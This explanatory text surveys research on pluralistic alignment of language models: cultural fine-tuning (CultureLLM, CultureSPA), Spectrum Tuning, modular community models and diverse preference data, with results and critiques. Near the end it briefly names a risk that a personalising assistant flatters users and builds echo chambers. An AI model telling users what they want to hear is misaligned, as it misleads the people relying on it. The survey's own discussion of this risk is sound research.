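A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. In the table, the distributional model gives each user only one view, so half the users get only "yes". It would suit a researcher testing a survey, but it wouldn't help someone trying to decide. The Overton answer gives that person more to think about, although it is longer and leaves the decision open. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes an argument that Overton pluralism is compatible with current training because long conversational answers typically include a few perspectives. Sorensen and colleagues are less sure, since people tend to prefer assertive answers and preference tuning may therefore discourage a model from presenting several perspectives.

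The distributional kind is the easiest to measure. Sorensen and colleagues compared how models and real populations answered international opinion surveys, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance from American respondents was 0.37 for the base model and 0.53 for the finished assistant. They also tested Alpaca, a version of the original LLaMA fine-tuned only on demonstrations. Its distance from American respondents was 0.41, against 0.38 for its base model, and the increase was larger for Japan (0.40 to 0.45) and Germany (0.40 to 0.47). Demonstrations alone can therefore move a model away from a population's distribution of answers, at least when another model has written them.

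### Demonstrations from other cultures

The most direct remedy is to add demonstrations that reflect other views. In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) did this with very little data. They paired each of 50 questions from the World Values Survey with a culture's average answer, identifying each culture by its main language. For Arabic they used respondents in Jordan and Iraq, and for Spanish those in Mexico and Argentina.

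They then created more versions of each question and kept the answers the same. GPT-4 reworded each question, software discarded rewordings that strayed too far from the original meaning, and GPT-4 supplied synonyms for some of the words in those that remained. Five rewordings of each of the 50 questions, with two versions of each rewording, gave 500 new examples per culture. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on them cost about $6 per culture.

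The nine resulting models scored an average of 8.1% higher than GPT-3.5 on 59 sets of test items from the nine cultures. A single model trained on all nine cultures gained a little over 4%. Performance on all tasks fell when the researchers increased the number of generated examples from 500 to 1,000.

Nearly all the tests asked the model to classify texts, for example as offensive or as spam, which is weak evidence of how it would help someone. In a smaller test with 65 open questions, Gemini Pro rated the new models' answers above GPT-3.5's for eight of the nine cultures. Li and colleagues explain that GPT-3.5 often discussed several perspectives and urged respect, whereas their models gave a clear opinion. They count this as an improvement, but by the definitions above it replaces Overton pluralism with steering towards one fixed perspective.

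Using averages is a more serious weakness, because it gives each of the nine cultures one standard answer to a question and removes the disagreement within that culture. One survey item states that men make better political leaders than women, and the Arabic model's training answer is "strongly agree". This model serves a Jordanian who disagrees no better than GPT-3.5 does. The rewording also introduced some odd questions. In one of the researchers' examples, a statement about making one's parents proud became one about bringing them "vanity".

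A small amount of data can extend an assistant to new languages without necessarily giving it new values. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham and colleagues (2024) found that adding 40 examples in other languages to an English set substantially improved how well a model followed instructions in those languages, and even in languages absent from the tuning data. A multilingual assistant may therefore still offer only one kind of help, because it can answer in Turkish or Hindi in the same manner as its English demonstrations. Demonstrations by speakers of each language, such as Aya's, could in principle teach it other ways of helping.

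### Naming a group in the request

If a model has already learned how different people would respond, developers can use that knowledge instead of collecting new answers. The simplest way is to name a culture in the system message and instruct the model to answer accordingly. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) notes that this works less well for cultures the model has learned little about.

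Xu, Leng and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect with a method called CultureSPA. They had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 write about 13,000 survey-style questions and answer each one 19 times, once with no culture named and once as a person from each of 18 countries. They kept an answer only if naming the country had changed it, which happened in roughly 27% of cases. They then trained the model on the remaining 62,127 answers, with the country named in the prompt.

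To test the effect of training, they asked the model questions from the World Values Survey and scored its answers against the majority answer in each country, with 100 as a perfect match. Training raised the average score from 66.22 to 67.29. Combining it with more elaborate prompts raised the score to 69.11.

The gain is small. For comparison, Xu and colleagues also trained the model on answers that had stayed the same after they named a country. This moved it closer to countries such as Canada, Britain and Australia and further from those in Asia and Africa. Its default answers, given with no country named, were evidently already close to the first group, so training on them strengthened the existing lean.

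One CultureSPA model for all 18 countries did slightly better than 18 separate ones (67.29 against 66.75), the reverse of the CultureLLM result. The tests were very different, and a half-point difference is too small to show which approach is better. CultureSPA also doesn't check its training data against any outside source. The model learns from its own answers about Nigerians or Koreans, and any stereotype that changes its answer passes the filter.

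### Many answers in one sequence

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) made a larger change to the demonstrations. They began each sequence with a description of a task and followed it with many outputs from the same source in random order, rather than pairing each prompt with one response. The outputs might be one person's survey answers, poems in a certain form, or draws from a random distribution. They assembled data for more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources and set some sources aside for testing.

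The loss is still cross-entropy, and it covers only the outputs. Write z for the description, xⱼ for any input that comes with the j-th output, such as a survey question, and yⱼ for the output itself. Then

L = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | z, x₁, y₁, …, xⱼ₋₁, yⱼ₋₁, xⱼ)

For the first output, the model has only the description and perhaps an input. These don't determine which of many valid outputs will follow, so the model does best by spreading its probability over all of them in proportion to how likely each one is. For later outputs, it does best by using the earlier ones to infer what kind of source produced them.

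An invented example shows how large this adjustment should be. Suppose that the outputs come from one adviser. Six in ten advisers give direct advice 90% of the time, and the other four give it 20% of the time. Before seeing anything, the model should expect direct advice with a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%. If the adviser's first answer is a question instead, the probability that this is one of the direct advisers falls to

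0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 16%

and the model should then expect direct advice with a probability of 0.16 × 0.9 + 0.84 × 0.2 = 31%. A second question would lower this to 22%. An ordinary assistant that is nearly certain of direct advice from the start would need far more evidence before it changed its prediction.

The researchers left out the description in an average of a fifth of the sequences, and did not train on the first output in those sequences, so that the model also learned to rely on examples alone. They trained for only one pass through the data to avoid overconfidence.

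The researchers applied the method to base models with 8 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, then compared the resulting models with each family's base model and ordinary assistant. One test used 22 tasks that each had many valid outputs, which a program could check. Each model produced 100 outputs per task at temperature 1, and the researchers counted the distinct valid ones. Another test used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, to compare the models' probabilities with known distributions, mostly of people's answers. The figures are averages across the three families.

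| Measure | Spectrum Tuning | Base model | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct valid outputs, given a description | 36.7 | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| Distinct valid outputs, given three examples | 42.1 | 37.2 | 21.5 |
| Distinct valid outputs, given both | 49.2 | 44.2 | 20.7 |
| Divergence from the known distribution | 0.069 | 0.083 | 0.228 |

Given only a description, the base models rarely produced valid output, and the assistants mostly repeated themselves. Spectrum Tuning avoided both problems. Its advantage also held at temperatures from 0.5 to 10, which addresses an objection to several of the altered loss functions.

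Ordinary post-training made the models worse at using examples to override their defaults, though they could still use examples in other ways. On tasks that require a model to adjust to a particular person or source, post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On general tests of ability, where examples only prompt the model to use what it already knows, it lowered accuracy in 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8.

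When predicting a person's answers to the World Values Survey, the Gemma assistant was wrong only slightly more often than the base model, but it assigned far too much probability to its guesses. Given up to about 20 of the person's other answers, it predicted the next one correctly 40.4% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the base model and 42.6% after Spectrum Tuning. Its average loss, however, was 4.10, compared with 1.50 for the base model and 1.36 after Spectrum Tuning. A loss of 4.10 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1.7% for the answer the person actually gave, and a loss of 1.36 to about 26%.

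Sorensen and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered. When they trained only on the first output of each sequence, the version closest to ordinary instruction tuning, the models did about as well with a description alone (37.9 distinct valid outputs) but worse with three examples (33.0). Seeing many outputs together thus helps a model adapt to examples, but one output at a time is enough for variety if the data contains many different outputs for similar descriptions, as the mixture result for cross-entropy would predict.

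Training that started from the ordinary assistants instead of the base models gave nearly the same results, with 33.4 distinct valid outputs per description and the same average divergence of 0.069. About 39,000 training sequences were enough to restore variety that post-training had suppressed but apparently not erased.

On standard tests, however, the tuned models do about as well as base models and generally worse than ordinary assistants. In a human evaluation with open-ended requests, the Gemma version gave a larger number of distinct, usable responses than the assistant. But on one of the two sets of requests it did no better than the base model given a few examples, partly because it often ignored instructions such as "in five words". The researchers suggest that giving one excellent reply may conflict so much with covering a range of possible replies that developers will need separate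 models.

### A model for each community

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system that adds smaller models alongside an unchanged main assistant. The researchers fine-tuned six copies of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on news or social media from the political left, centre and right. Each copy comments on the user's request, and the main model uses the comments in one of three ways.

For a range of views, it summarises all the comments in one response. For a requested view, it picks the comment that fits best and bases its response on that one. For a population's distribution, it answers once with each comment in view, and software averages the resulting probabilities:

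d = Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the distribution of answers given community i's comment, and wᵢ is that community's share of the population. If three communities make up 40%, 35% and 25% of a population, and their comments lead to 80%, 50% and 10% support for a policy, the combined support is 52%.

Across the models tested, the responses covered 68.5% more of the values that a reference dataset lists for each situation. On international opinion surveys, the average distance between ChatGPT's answers and those of real populations fell from 0.435 to 0.316. Simply telling a model to reflect diverse values gave less reliable gains and often produced answers that followed a rigid "on one hand, on the other" template.

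The design lets a developer add a community without retraining the main model. The original six communities came from mainly American sources, and the system's match improved by 25.8% with American respondents but only 9.3% with Nigerian ones. Adding a model trained on texts about African cultures reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by a further 6.7% on average.

But the main model still determines what the user reads. On average, the final response reflected only about half of the communities' comments, and a third of its sentences contained material that no community had supplied. An assistant with one settled manner will probably summarise any sources in that manner. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several views without a separate summariser.

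Running seven models instead of one also costs more. And anyone can train a community model, including a group that wants its hatred represented.

### Preferences that can show disagreement

Preference tuning may not restore variety even if developers ask a wider range of people, and the second part of the study by Zhang and colleagues shows why. In their example, a bereaved user says that they are struggling. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every response on offer is secular, both groups have to choose one of those, and the data will contain no sign that they disagree.

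This is the usual situation. The researchers had each of the 21 models write four responses to a request, the most that people normally compare. On average, only 15% of these sets included a response that expressed traditional values. That is roughly the rate expected if each response had a 4% chance of doing so, since 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because wording can become more random without the values changing.

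They solve this by generating the four responses together, prompting for "four responses that represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with at least one response stressing security rose from 30% to 53%, although neither value was mentioned in the prompt.

To test whether this affects what a model can learn, they took the opening requests from PRISM and trained Llama models towards each end of the two scales in turn. GPT-4o picked the response in each set that was closest to the target value. The training methods included DPO, reinforcement learning, and supervised training on the picked responses, which is instruction tuning with selected demonstrations. When the candidates had been generated independently, the trained models beat the originals only about as often as chance would predict, even with candidates from 21 different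 models, because choosing among demonstrations cannot teach a kind of answer that the pool hardly contains. When the candidates had been generated together, the trained models won about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

The same GPT-4o judge chose the training responses and scored the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn the values but not that people would like the models better. The researchers have since collected human choices in the same way. Their Community Alignment dataset has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries, 66% of them in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so developers can see whether a split is six to four or nine to one. Most preference datasets have one judgement per prompt, so they cannot show how opinion divides.

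When people disagree about which response is better, a model trained on all their comparisons without information about who made them may learn only the majority's choice. The data supports several kinds of helpfulness only if training keeps track of which people or groups made each comparison, or rewards responses that present more than one view.

### Stereotypes, flattery and missed cues

Steering an assistant by group risks stereotyping. Sorensen and colleagues warn in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that broad attributes can hide differences among the people they are meant to represent, and models told to answer as a member of a demographic group do make such errors. CultureLLM and CultureSPA have this problem by design, because both reduce a country or language to one answer per question. Examples from the individual user are a safer basis. If a user has twice asked for short answers,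 or has mentioned that they will discuss a decision with their parents, the assistant has more direct evidence about them than their nationality would provide. Spectrum Tuning is a step toward this approach, since much of its data comes from individuals, but an assistant would have to store more about each user to apply the approach.

An assistant that adapts to its users might also tell them what they want to hear. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, list echo chambers among the risks of personalisation. One answer is to vary tone, emphasis and values but keep the facts the same. Two parents with different values could get different advice on how to talk to a reluctant grandparent about a vaccine, but the same information on whether it is safe.

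The *Roadmap*'s definitions only partly establish this boundary. An answer counts as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if an overwhelming majority agrees with it. It counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree, so a popular misconception could count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues allow for additional top-down restrictions and acknowledge the danger of false balance, but someone then has to decide which popular views to exclude. This leaves part of the decision with developers, even though pluralism was supposed to loosen their single standard.

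Miao and colleagues also found that a model may recognise a user's background and still not act on it, which is a more basic obstacle. They wrote conversations with hints about the user's country, such as a thermometer bought from the French retailer Fnac, and ended each with a question about a picture, such as what temperature it showed. A good answer uses the unit the user would expect. They chose units as an easy case because a country's standard is clear and using it is unlikely to make anyone feel stereotyped.

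The tests covered Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. When asked directly, the best model in each family named the user's country about 80% of the time after one hint and almost always after two. The models' choice of units improved much more slowly with more hints. They did far better when prompted to work out the user's background before answering, which nearly closed the gap in the larger models. Most of the models are small, so the largest current assistants may do better without such help.

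Models still lack knowledge in harder cases. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 2025 models on difficult everyday tasks from 51 regions, and the best model answered 44.48% correctly. But the experiment with units suggests that adding knowledge won't be enough if demonstrations rarely show an assistant using what it has learned about the person it is talking to. A developer could write such demonstrations by putting the same question after different conversations and giving a different good answer each time.

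Many conversations begin with no hints about the user. When Miao and colleagues removed such hints, the models usually declined to guess the user's country, and when they did guess, they most often chose the United States. Yet they mostly answered in metric units, which few Americans would expect. Even an assistant that adapts well would need a default for users it knows nothing about, and its developer would have to choose that default.
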